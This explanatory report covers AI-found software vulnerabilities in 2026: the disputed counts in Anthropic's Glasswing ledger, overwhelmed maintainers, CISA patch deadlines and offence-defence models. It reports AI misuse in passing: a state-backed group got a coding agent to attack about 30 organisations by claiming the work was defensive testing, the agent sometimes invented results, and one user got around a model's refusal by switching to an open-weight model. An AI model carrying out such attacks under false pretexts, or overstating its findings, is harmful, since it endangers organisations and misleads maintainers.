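Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave software companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had similarly capable models. Anthropic also searched open-source software itself and reported flaws to the people, often volunteers, who maintain each program. At the launch it said it had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, and it later raised the figure to more than 10,000.

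In May, Anthropic began publishing a ledger of potential flaws it had found in open-source software. The initial count was 23,019, including many that nobody outside Anthropic had confirmed. In July, Garrity found that only 126 had become published CVEs and that attackers had used one.

His next review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), was harsher. By 2 November the ledger contained 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. It had also withdrawn 419 findings and marked about 1,650 as duplicates, which Garrity saw as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while the reports waited. From his own search of public records, he credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers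 had used two of them. He called the ledger's figures a "staggering failure" and questioned whether the project had been mostly marketing.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures against Anthropic's public dashboard. The individual numbers were right, but some did not measure what VulnCheck thought they measured.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
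| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

The 629 include flaws that maintainers patched without replying to Anthropic's report. Maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, so the patch rate is more fairly measured against the number of flaws reported to them than against the total. By that measure, they had patched about 12%, compared with the 0.6% implied by VulnCheck's figures. This is still low, but it suggests a shortage of people to check and repair flaws more than a lack of real ones. Anthropic says that human checking limits the pace and that it has confirmed some flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

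The ledger also omits flaws that Anthropic's partners find in their own products. Microsoft or Cisco can use Mythos Preview to find a flaw and patch it without reporting it to the ledger. This reply to VulnCheck comes from Cornelißen, not Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell how many such fixes there are, but the jump in Chrome's disclosures may include some, since Google has confirmed that it takes part in the project.

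The critics have a better case on the quality of the findings. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings checked by outside firms were valid, but those firms checked only about 17% of the total, and Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings and found only one flaw, which was low severity. Of 34 later reports that curl published, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

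Claude and maintainers also disagreed about severity. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When Anthropic opened a scanning service to open-source projects in October, it acknowledged that some maintainers thought its ratings were too high. By then, nearly 5,000 unchecked reports had gone to projects that asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them.

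Both critics have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, which checks every finding before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. A service of that size can check everything, but checking 38,000 findings would take far more people.

Garrity takes the fact that attackers have used only two of the 442 CVEs as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. At the overall rate of 1.4%, they would have used about six, but the numbers are small and many of the flaws are recent. The project was also meant to keep the rate low. If maintainers patch a flaw before attackers discover it, the flaw never enters a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, however dangerous it would have been. In Garrity's wider July sample, attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, which is close to the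 rate for all flaws.

### What the counts leave out

A catalogue entry means that someone has used a flaw at least once, but it does not record how many victims there were or what they lost. WannaCry did a lot of damage but spread mainly through one flaw, so it would add very little to a yearly count. A hundred exploited flaws in obscure website add-ons would add far more to the count, but might together do much less damage.

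Verizon's annual study of data breaches comes closer to measuring harm. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route. That share could rise just because another route, such as stolen passwords, became less common. Tenable also reports that the median time organisations took to install a patch had grown by 11 days over the past year. Recent editions of Verizon's study have covered the year to the end of October. If this one does too, its data end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before most of the surge in disclosures.

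Beek thinks more flaws may do little to increase harm, because attackers already had plenty of ways in. Many organisations leave the control pages of their systems open to the internet without a password, and an intruder who can use one has no reason to spend months building a complicated exploit. Of the newly exploited flaws Rapid7 counted, 62% needed neither a login nor any action by the victim. But cheaper AI labour could increase harm without any new flaws, by letting attackers try far more of these open systems.

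## How are security teams changing the way they work?

Security teams developed their routine for handling flaws when finding one took a skilled person days or weeks. The routine at curl, the data transfer program, is typical. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), several members of the security team spend a few hours to several days deciding whether the report is valid. They quickly dismiss most reports. When a report is valid, they agree on the flaw's severity with the person who sent it and write a first patch.

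Meanwhile, everyone involved observes an embargo, telling nobody else about the flaw until the patch is ready. Under curl's earlier disclosure policy, the team prepared the fix in a private copy of the code and warned Linux distributors, who package curl for their own users, no more than ten days before the release. The security team for the programming language OCaml usually sets an embargo of 90 days. On release day the project publishes the patch and a description of the flaw, and users install the patch over the following weeks. Some are slow to notice it. According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, most services certified under its older rules scanned for flaws once a month.

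Each step depends on an assumption about time.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Private report | Nobody else will find the flaw soon |
| Assessment | Reports arrive slowly enough for people to check each one |
| Embargo | The secret will last for weeks or months |
| Publication | Attackers need days or longer to turn a patch into an exploit |
| Installation | Most users have weeks before an attacker reaches them |

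Secrecy had a drawback even when these assumptions held. *The life of a curl security bug* (2017) calls secrecy the weakest part of the project's procedure, because few people have built or tested a fix that the team wrote in private. The team had only the last 48 hours before a release to try the fix on more systems.

### Why private reports were special

Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for Go, Google's programming language. He taught new members that they could ignore an ordinary request from a user, but not a vulnerability report. Someone who reports a flaw privately tells the project about it and keeps quiet while the team fixes it. In return, the project owes that person a prompt reply, an investigation and public credit.

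Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that a researcher's knowledge of a security flaw, and silence about it, are no longer worth much. He writes that language models are as good as almost any security researcher, so maintainers can run one themselves and find the same flaws. Attackers can do this too, so a researcher's silence no longer keeps a flaw from them. He says the hard part is telling real flaws from false alarms, and a stranger's report doesn't help with that because maintainers have to check it as carefully as a model's output. He concludes that projects should concentrate on sorting reports, fixing flaws quickly and preventing new ones.

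His argument requires different people's models to find the same flaws. The duplicates among Project Glasswing's findings suggest that they often do, but nobody has shown that this is true of most flaws. Valsorda also qualifies his claim that "anyone" can run such models, estimating that open-weight models will take one to three months to catch up. In July, AISI estimated their lag at four to seven months. Until they catch up, keeping a flaw secret can still protect people from attackers who lack the best models and give a company time to patch, as it did for BeyondTrust's cloud customers.

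### A rumour can be enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain OCaml, found that an embargo can fail within minutes. Within about ten minutes of developers sharing a patch for discussion, his website was receiving probes for the type of flaw that the patch addressed (Willison, 2026). He would normally have expected this to take a few days, and concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories.

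He then set his own AI agents to look for the flaw, and they found it "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). He could therefore have exploited it well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This was one flaw, and the probes don't show that an attack succeeded or that AI was behind them. Madhavapeddy's agents also had a hint, so their success doesn't prove Valsorda's claim that attackers can find the same flaws without one. But hints often leak during embargoes. A colleague may mention a problem with file names, or a project may announce an urgent release without giving a reason. Attackers used to have to do a lot of searching to find a flaw from such a hint, and agents can now do much of it.

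A patch reveals far more about a vulnerability than a rumour does, because it shows which lines of code changed. In November 2026, Google reported that it had found an AI tool designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Google's analysts had previously only suspected that AI was making this work easier. The tool shows that somebody is trying to automate it, but not how often the attempt succeeds. If such tools work well, users who wait weeks to install a patch can no longer count on attackers needing that long to write an exploit.

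### When reports outnumber repairs

The assumption that people can check every report is also failing. Rclone, a program for managing files in cloud storage, received about 20 vulnerability reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, said on the forum Hacker News that about 75% of them contained something worth looking at, Willison reports. He therefore can't dismiss most of them quickly. He also has to wait three to four weeks for GitHub, which hosts the code, to assign a CVE identifier, up from two or three days.

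A security team can fall behind quickly if flaws start arriving twice as fast. Suppose it can fix 100 flaws a week. It keeps up if 90 arrive each week, but if 180 arrive, its backlog grows by 80 a week and reaches 1,040 after 13 weeks. If the team fixes flaws in order of arrival, it then takes more than ten weeks to get to a new one.

A backlog takes much longer to clear than to build up. If arrivals fell back to 90 a week, the team would need 104 weeks to clear its backlog with ten spare fixes a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that the flood of patches had peaked. Even if he is right, some teams could take a long time to catch up.

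In May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". One remedy is to add staff, as Bank of America later did when it brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Few organisations can afford that, but much smaller ones also have to install Microsoft's monthly updates. The October 2026 update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

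The other remedy is to choose which flaws to fix first. Suppose attackers will use 1.4% of the flaws in the example, roughly the recent share. Of the 2,340 flaws that arrive in 13 weeks, attackers will use about 33. A team that fixes flaws in order of arrival will still have about 15 of those in its backlog. If the team instead uses a rule that marks a tenth of all flaws as urgent and catches 80% of those that attackers will use, it can fix the 18 urgent flaws each week and 82 of the others. The backlog is still 1,040, but it contains only about three flaws that attackers will use.

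### The American deadlines

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to make this kind of choice. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive, which agencies must obey, though it does not cover national security systems. CISA's reason for issuing it was that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders even less time between a patch and its exploitation. For each flaw, an agency must answer four questions:

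- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The two possible answers to each question give 16 combinations, which Tenable describes as a 16-tier matrix. According to the Taiwanese article *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to patch a flaw, or can wait until the system's next upgrade, depending on the answers. The three-day deadline applies to a known exploited flaw on a publicly exposed system if an attacker can automate the attack or gain total control. Weekends count. An agency that can't patch in time can disable the system or take it off the internet.

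For the most dangerous flaws, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, because patching doesn't remove someone who is already inside.

The law firm Wiley Rein considers the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Its *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that the three-day limit assumes a patch or workaround already exists. Agencies may also struggle to verify whether an attack can be automated or how much control it would give the attacker. FedRAMP deals with some of this uncertainty by requiring cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise.

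Wiley Rein also notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed. Attackers used the BeyondTrust flaw for at least three days in February before CISA listed it, and an agency that met CISA's deadline could still have had intruders for almost a week. The questions also treat each flaw separately, although an attacker can combine several, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

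Agencies don't have to start meeting the new deadlines until 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how many can. The previous directive, from 2021, did not penalise agencies that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. By contrast, cloud providers that haven't adopted FedRAMP's matching rules by 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. FedRAMP had originally planned to give them until January 2028.

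CISA has already set some very short deadlines for individual flaws. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

### Handling lesser flaws in public

Some open-source projects have cut back on secrecy. In June, curl announced it would close its vulnerability reporting channels for a month. Valsorda at first thought this went too far, but a few days later admitted he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

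Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub. It keeps only reports of high and critical flaws private, though researchers who are unsure can still report privately. OCaml similarly uses private channels for high-impact flaws and a public database for low-impact ones.

The change at curl is fairly small, because its earlier policy already let developers add fixes for lesser flaws to the public code, as long as they didn't mention security. This hid a flaw only if nobody studied every change, and automated tools can now do that easily. Working openly lets more people test a fix and saves the team from running an embargo. But several weeks can pass between the public report and the release that contains the fix, leaving users exposed.

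The division also depends on judging a flaw's severity correctly before the team has studied it. AI-generated reports often exaggerate, according to Catanzaro (2026) in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*. Some maintainers of GNOME, a Linux desktop environment that Catanzaro works on, have banned AI-generated reports. He opposes the bans, saying that most vulnerability reports now come from AI and most are fairly good, so refusing them means refusing nearly all reports. He concedes that even good reports can overwhelm volunteers if enough arrive.

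### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

Installing patches faster also carries a risk, because a patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. In November 2026 a run of outages hit large American organisations, and many people, including Senator Mark Warner, blamed hurried patching. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had given Congress the same explanation. Stanciuc, who repeated this claim for The Next Web, noted that her publication had not verified it.

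In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) collected public information about nine outages between 12 and 17 November. He found explicit reports of vulnerability patching in only one, at the NSA. He found no cause for the outages at Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott. The table lists the other six, with details from ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) and Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026).

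| Organisation | Reported cause | Explicitly linked to security patching? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Hidden Windows defect, exposed by planned maintenance and heavy traffic | No |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Equipment upgrade in Arkansas that flooded the network | No |
| Workday | Backup site that wrote to live databases | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | No |
| Apple | Internal update | No |
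| NSA | Systems that failed to restart after PHP patches | Yes |

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect came from an update in July. An "internal update" at Apple could have included security fixes, so the lack of an established link between the outages and such fixes may partly reflect how little the companies have disclosed. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had "fully explained anything". Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, received 6.4 million from the US in a week. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector's head of research nevertheless saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend.

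There is good evidence that patching disrupted the NSA's systems. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said publicly that patching had stopped some systems from coming back up, and Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reported three days of disruption. The link to AI is unproven, however. On 18 November, Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote that it was still unknown whether a person or an AI system had found the PHP flaw. It's also unclear whether the NSA rushed the patching, since its network failed three weeks after CISA's deadline for civilian agencies became news. The claim that AI-driven patching caused the other outages is plausible but unsupported.

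More patches could cause more outages even if nobody hurried. Suppose each patch has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious failure. An organisation that installs 170 patches a month then has about a 16% chance of at least one failure that month. With 1,400 patches, the chance is about 75%. The real odds are unknown, but the example shows why a manager might reasonably delay low-risk patches, as the CISA directive allows.

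### Preventing flaws and fixing them automatically

A team can also reduce the number of flaws that need patching by writing software in memory-safe languages. In C and C++, the programmer has to manage the computer's memory, and a small mistake can let an attacker read or change data that the program should protect. Memory-safe languages, such as OCaml and Rust, prevent most of these mistakes. Catanzaro says even experienced developers can't reliably write secure code in unsafe languages, which GNOME mostly uses. Replacing that much code would take years, so in the meantime he wants every project to scan its code with AI before attackers do.

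Memory safety doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. *Security issues to look out for in OCaml* warns that two components that are each secure on their own can be insecure together. The probes that reached Madhavapeddy's website were attempts to make a program open files outside the folder it was supposed to use, which can happen even if the program has no memory errors.

AI can also write patches. Craig-Wood uses it to sort rclone's reports and draft fixes, but he still reviews the results, and the reports take up a huge amount of his time. How much automated fixing helps depends on how much of the work it removes. If AI removes a share s of the time each fix takes, a team that used to fix 100 flaws a week can fix

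100 / (1 − s).

To keep up with 180 flaws a week, the team in the earlier example would have to cut the time it spends on each fix by at least 44%. If writing the patch takes a third of the time and checking takes the rest, a tool that writes every patch instantly raises output only to 150 a week. The team would also need faster ways to confirm that a flaw is real and that the patch doesn't break anything else.

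Formal verification could do part of that checking. Developers write a precise specification of what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A proof can cover every input the specification allows, while ordinary tests try only a limited number. For example, developers could prove that a program never opens a file outside a given folder, whatever name a visitor types. The proof would rule out the kind of flaw that Madhavapeddy's visitors were looking for, provided the specification is right and the rest of the system behaves as the proof assumes. It would not reveal a danger that the developers forgot to specify.

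## Does growing capability help attackers or defenders more?

Automatic patching and formal proofs help software owners, but attackers can use the same AI systems to search that software for flaws. Whether attacks become easier or harder when both sides improve depends on the offence-defence balance. This balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Military theorists developed the idea to study invasions. If a country needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1.

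Using a single ratio like this means assuming that scale doesn't matter, so that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) reject that assumption in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In their example, an attacker can go through any gap in a border wall, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it. Doubling both sides' budgets could therefore make an easy invasion very difficult.

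They found a similar pattern when both sides spend more looking for software flaws. The extra spending helps attackers at first and defenders later. Better AI has much the same effect as a bigger budget, because it finds more flaws per dollar.

### A program with 100 flaws

A simple example, based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find a share f of them, independently of each other, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker finds 100 × f flaws, and the defender has missed a share 1 − f of those. On average, the attacker is left with

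100 × f × (1 − f)

usable flaws. If each side finds a tenth of the flaws, the attacker has 9. If each finds half, the attacker has 25. If each finds nine-tenths, the attacker is back to 9.

When both sides search badly, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. When both search well, the attacker finds almost every flaw, but the defender has already fixed most of them. The attacker does best when each side finds half of the flaws (f = 0.5). After that, the defender's position improves slowly, and the attacker's expected number of usable flaws doesn't fall below one until both sides find about 99% of all flaws.

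Nobody knows how many flaws a real program has, so f can't be measured directly. Repeat discoveries give a rough indication, because in the example f is the chance that one side has also found a flaw the other side knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2005 argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers have rarely rediscovered the flaws defenders find, so fixing those flaws achieves little. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND supported his argument, though not conclusively. If he was right, software was near the low end of the curve, where better searching favours attackers. By November 2026 Anthropic had marked about 4% of Project Glasswing's findings as duplicates, which also looks low, but outside firms had checked only a small part of the findings.

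### Finding flaws without fixing them

The defender in the example fixes every flaw it finds, which few real defenders can do. If it fixes only a share r of the flaws it finds, the attacker is left with 100 × f × (1 − r × f) usable flaws.

| Share of found flaws that the defender fixes | Usable flaws at f = 0.1 | At f = 0.5 | At f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Four-fifths | 9 | 30 | 25 |
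| One-fifth | 10 | 45 | 74 |

Repair therefore matters as much as discovery. The attacker's position is strongest at f = 1/(2r), and f can't exceed 1. If the defender fixes less than half of what it finds, that peak is above 1, so every improvement in searching that both sides share makes the defender's position worse.

A fix also protects only the users who install it. Suppose the software's maker fixes 80% of the flaws it finds and a customer has installed 60% of those fixes. For that customer r is 0.48, just under the threshold. At f = 0.9, a customer who installs every fix faces 25 usable flaws, while one who installs none faces 90. The same advance in AI can therefore favour either defenders or attackers, depending on how many of the fixes a customer installs.

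Project Glasswing has so far been on the wrong side of this threshold because, as of early November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise as they work through their backlog.

The results of the AI Cyber Challenge are more hopeful. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran this two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. The competition was easier than a maintainer's job in one respect, because the organisers knew the planted flaws and could test each patch against them. A maintainer has to decide whether an unfamiliar report is real and whether the fix will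 break something for users.

### Where real software differs from the example

Real programs keep gaining flaws because developers keep adding code. Suppose a program gains ten new flaws a month. If the defender removes half of the flaws present each month, the number settles at 20. If the defender removes nine-tenths, it settles at about 11, and no amount of searching after release can get it below ten. If developers use AI to write twice as much code of the same quality, all these flaw counts double.

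Software is growing. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports a record 19,671 changes to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, during the period when developers submit new work for a release. The kernel's source files now total 41.6 million lines. Many of the changes fix mistakes instead of adding features, so the record number of changes is not evidence that flaws are accumulating, though a fix can introduce a new flaw. Murphy and Stone cite Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, but may also help them design products with fewer flaws.

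Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the long run would "decisively favor defense" if tools let defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than developers introduce new ones.

The example also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Suppose each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws. By chance, they would have about 25 in common, leaving the attacker with 25 that the defender missed. If similar models lead them to 40 of the same flaws, the attacker has only 10 that the defender missed. However, an attacker can still use a shared flaw until the user installs the fix.

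Attackers and defenders also don't always have equally good AI. If the defender finds 90 of 100 flaws and the attacker independently finds ten, the attacker is left with one usable flaw on average. If the numbers are reversed, the attacker is left with 81. Project Glasswing aimed to give defenders the advantage by giving them early access to a model. That head start ends when attackers get similar models, and it protects only users who have installed the fixes by then.

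Defenders can also lose access to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department to Anthropic, requiring licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. An attacker running an open-weight model on their own machines would have been able to keep using it.

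Finally, many attacks don't need a software flaw. An attacker may persuade an employee to reveal a password, and nobody can fix that weakness permanently, the way a programmer can fix a line of code. Garfinkel and Dafoe left such attacks for later work, but their analysis of missiles suggests how they might differ from attacks on software. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, then on average one missile gets through when ten interceptors meet ten missiles, and ten get through when 100 meet 100. Growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the defender can't cover the whole sky. Deceptive messages could work the same way. If one in a thousand gets past both the filters and the reader's suspicion, sending ten times as many gets ten times as many through.

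Defenders can limit the damage when an attacker deceives an employee. Two-factor authentication, for instance, requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. A government survey that Murphy and Stone cite found that only 40% of British businesses had adopted it.

### The defenders' advantages

A company that writes its own software has the source code, the tests and the people who know what the program should do. Most importantly, it can search for flaws before release, when attackers have no copy to search. Murphy and Stone report that Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and that developers fixed it before it reached the public. A flaw removed before release never exposes anyone, and users don't have to install a patch.

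Large software makers can also fix large numbers of flaws. Microsoft fixed 974 in its September 2026 release and Oracle fixed 1,449 in one month, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

An attacker who gets in can still fail, because each step is another chance for someone to notice. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, like the one on AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, and each step has an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who can stop it. The attacker finishes only about 19% of the time. If the chance is 10% per step, that drops to about 3%. Real alarms aren't independent, since a trick that hides one step may also hide the next, so the attacker's true odds are probably better.

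There is some evidence that this advantage has survived recent progress. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found AI models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. Irregular's later tests found GPT-6 Astra much better than its predecessor at breaking in, but hardly better at evading detection. However, detection only helps if someone responds in time, so an organisation that leaves its alerts unread over a weekend gains little from it. Murphy and Stone cite a security company's demonstration in which AI agents stole data in a tiny fraction of the time that similar attacks used to take.

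Bug fixing may be starting to catch up with bug discovery in BPF, the part of the Linux kernel that lets people run small programs inside it under strict limits. On 8 November 2026, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that BPF's lead developer, Alexei Starovoitov, had told him fixes there were now coming in faster than new reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true" and that the balance might be starting to shift, but he thought most other areas had not reached that point and told readers not to expect it soon.

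The Register reported this as a sign that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked, but Torvalds had not gone that far. Later test versions of the same release did not support that reading. Torvalds called the fourth one huge, with small fixes everywhere, according to González (2026), in *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4*. The fifth was also large, and sk (2026), in *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC5 Released*, links its error-handling fixes to language models. lacyc3 (2026), in *Megjelent a Linux 7.4-rc5*, reports that Torvalds was getting tired of such large versions so late in the cycle and planned to be stricter about what he accepted.

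AI may not be the only reason for the volume. Rudra (2026) points out in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* that developers expect version 7.4 to receive long-term support, which gives them a reason to get their work into it. The size of a release is also a poor measure of safety, because a large one may mean that many flaws remain or that developers are fixing them quickly. Starovoitov's comparison of fixes with reports is more informative, but it covers one part of one program, and a fix in the kernel's source code still has to reach the phones, routers and servers that run older versions.

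### The attackers' advantages

A defender who fixes nearly every flaw may still lose, because one flaw can be enough for an attacker. In the 100-flaw example, if both sides find 99% of the flaws and the defender fixes all it finds, the attacker still has about a 63% chance of having at least one usable flaw. If both sides find 99.9%, the chance drops to about 10%. Some attacks are harder because they need several flaws in combination, and a usable flaw doesn't guarantee that the attacker gets what he wants. Even so, removing 90% of the flaws doesn't necessarily prevent 90% of break-ins.

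Many devices never receive the fixes. A hospital may keep using a scanner after its maker stops supplying updates, and a family may never update its router. For these devices r is zero, so better searching only gives attackers more ways in.

Devices that have a patch available can be almost as exposed. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack began, and about a month before anyone published a working exploit. Many users still hadn't installed it when the attack began. Such delays become more dangerous as AI helps attackers write exploits sooner.

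Attackers also don't have to wait long for capable AI, because open-weight models follow the leading closed ones within months. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when AISI and its American counterpart tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Closed models have also been misused. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations by falsely presenting the work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data.

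Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers used mostly ordinary open-source tools, and the AI sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work. The campaign was new because a few operators could attack so many organisations at once. That scale matters because an attacker with 30 targets can fail at 25 and still profit from the other five, while each of the 30 organisations has to protect itself.

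Woodward and Rogoyski concluded in August 2026 that AI was exploiting existing gaps on a larger scale but did not yet create access "where cyber-hygiene is sound". The campaigns they had in mind relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. The Hugging Face break-in was already poor support for this conclusion because it used previously unknown flaws. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy weakens the conclusion further, although that network was not fully patched. Good basic security still stops many attacks, but it may no longer stop those by the best AI models.

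### Organisations that adopt late

Murphy and Stone argue that the debate about attackers and defenders overlooks most organisations. A calculation like Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumes that both sides invest more. If only the attacker does, the attacker clearly gains the advantage. Google can turn a new defensive technique into a research project within months, but an organisation that lags behind may not have adopted the old ones. In the British survey, only 19% of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

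Such neglect often went unexploited because skilled attackers were scarce, and many people with the skills took well-paid, legitimate software jobs instead. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by automating attackers' work and allowing people with little technical knowledge to carry out attacks.

They also expect the standard of adequate security to rise. A flaw in a program often has similar flaws nearby. An attacker with AI could find several and keep some in reserve, so that patching one wouldn't keep the attacker out. AI could also match lists of exposed machines with other public records to find a vulnerable company that nobody had noticed. An organisation that takes three years to reach today's best practice might still be too slow.

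Organisations don't always fix the problems they know about. Years before the 2017 breach, an audit at Equifax identified eight deficiencies in how it handled patches. The auditors recommended automatic patching tools and an accurate inventory of its systems. Equifax set deadlines that would probably have put most of these changes in place before the breach, but it did not make the changes. A similarly large attack on its competitor Experian a few years earlier hadn't prompted it to act either.

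Attackers may instead leave most companies alone because too much damage would provoke a government response. If so, cheaper attacks wouldn't necessarily mean many more of them. But Murphy and Stone argue that restraint gets harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't predict how much damage they will cause. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

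A better objection is that many small organisations don't defend themselves alone. Their phones update automatically, and they rent software from companies with large security teams. BeyondTrust's cloud customers automatically got a patch before the flaw became public. Murphy and Stone accept that leading companies' investments partly protect their customers, but note that many customers also run custom-built software and systems of their own. The argument is therefore strongest for organisations with old, custom-built systems and weakest for small firms that rely entirely on a few well-run online services.

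Murphy and Stone predicted in 2025 that attacks would increase sharply. The data don't yet clearly show this increase, but the prediction concerns the number of victims, which catalogues of exploited flaws don't record.

### Who pays for the transition?

Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated searching for vulnerabilities ambiguous, because more discoveries may help attackers while greater overlap between what attackers and defenders find helps defenders. The long-run case for defence is better, but it depends on repairs being made and installed as fast as vulnerabilities are found. Organisations will also benefit at different times. A browser maker that scans its code before release and updates users automatically could gain an advantage over attackers years before a hospital with equipment that nobody can patch.

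The added work is already straining maintainers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes kernel maintainers as saying they are "completely overwhelmed". Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, announced in November that he would generally stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains because there were too many AI-generated submissions. He told The Register that AI's share had grown to half of what he saw in review. If more reviewers do this, r could fall while f rises, the worst combination in the 100-flaw example.

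Countries without leading AI companies are in a similar position to late-adopting firms. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if advanced AI becomes necessary for defending power grids and hospitals, another government could remove part of a country's defences within days. They recommend negotiating guaranteed access, keeping open-weight models as a fallback, and continuing to spend on basic security. A fallback model several months behind would still be useful for finding old flaws, but attackers could have better tools.

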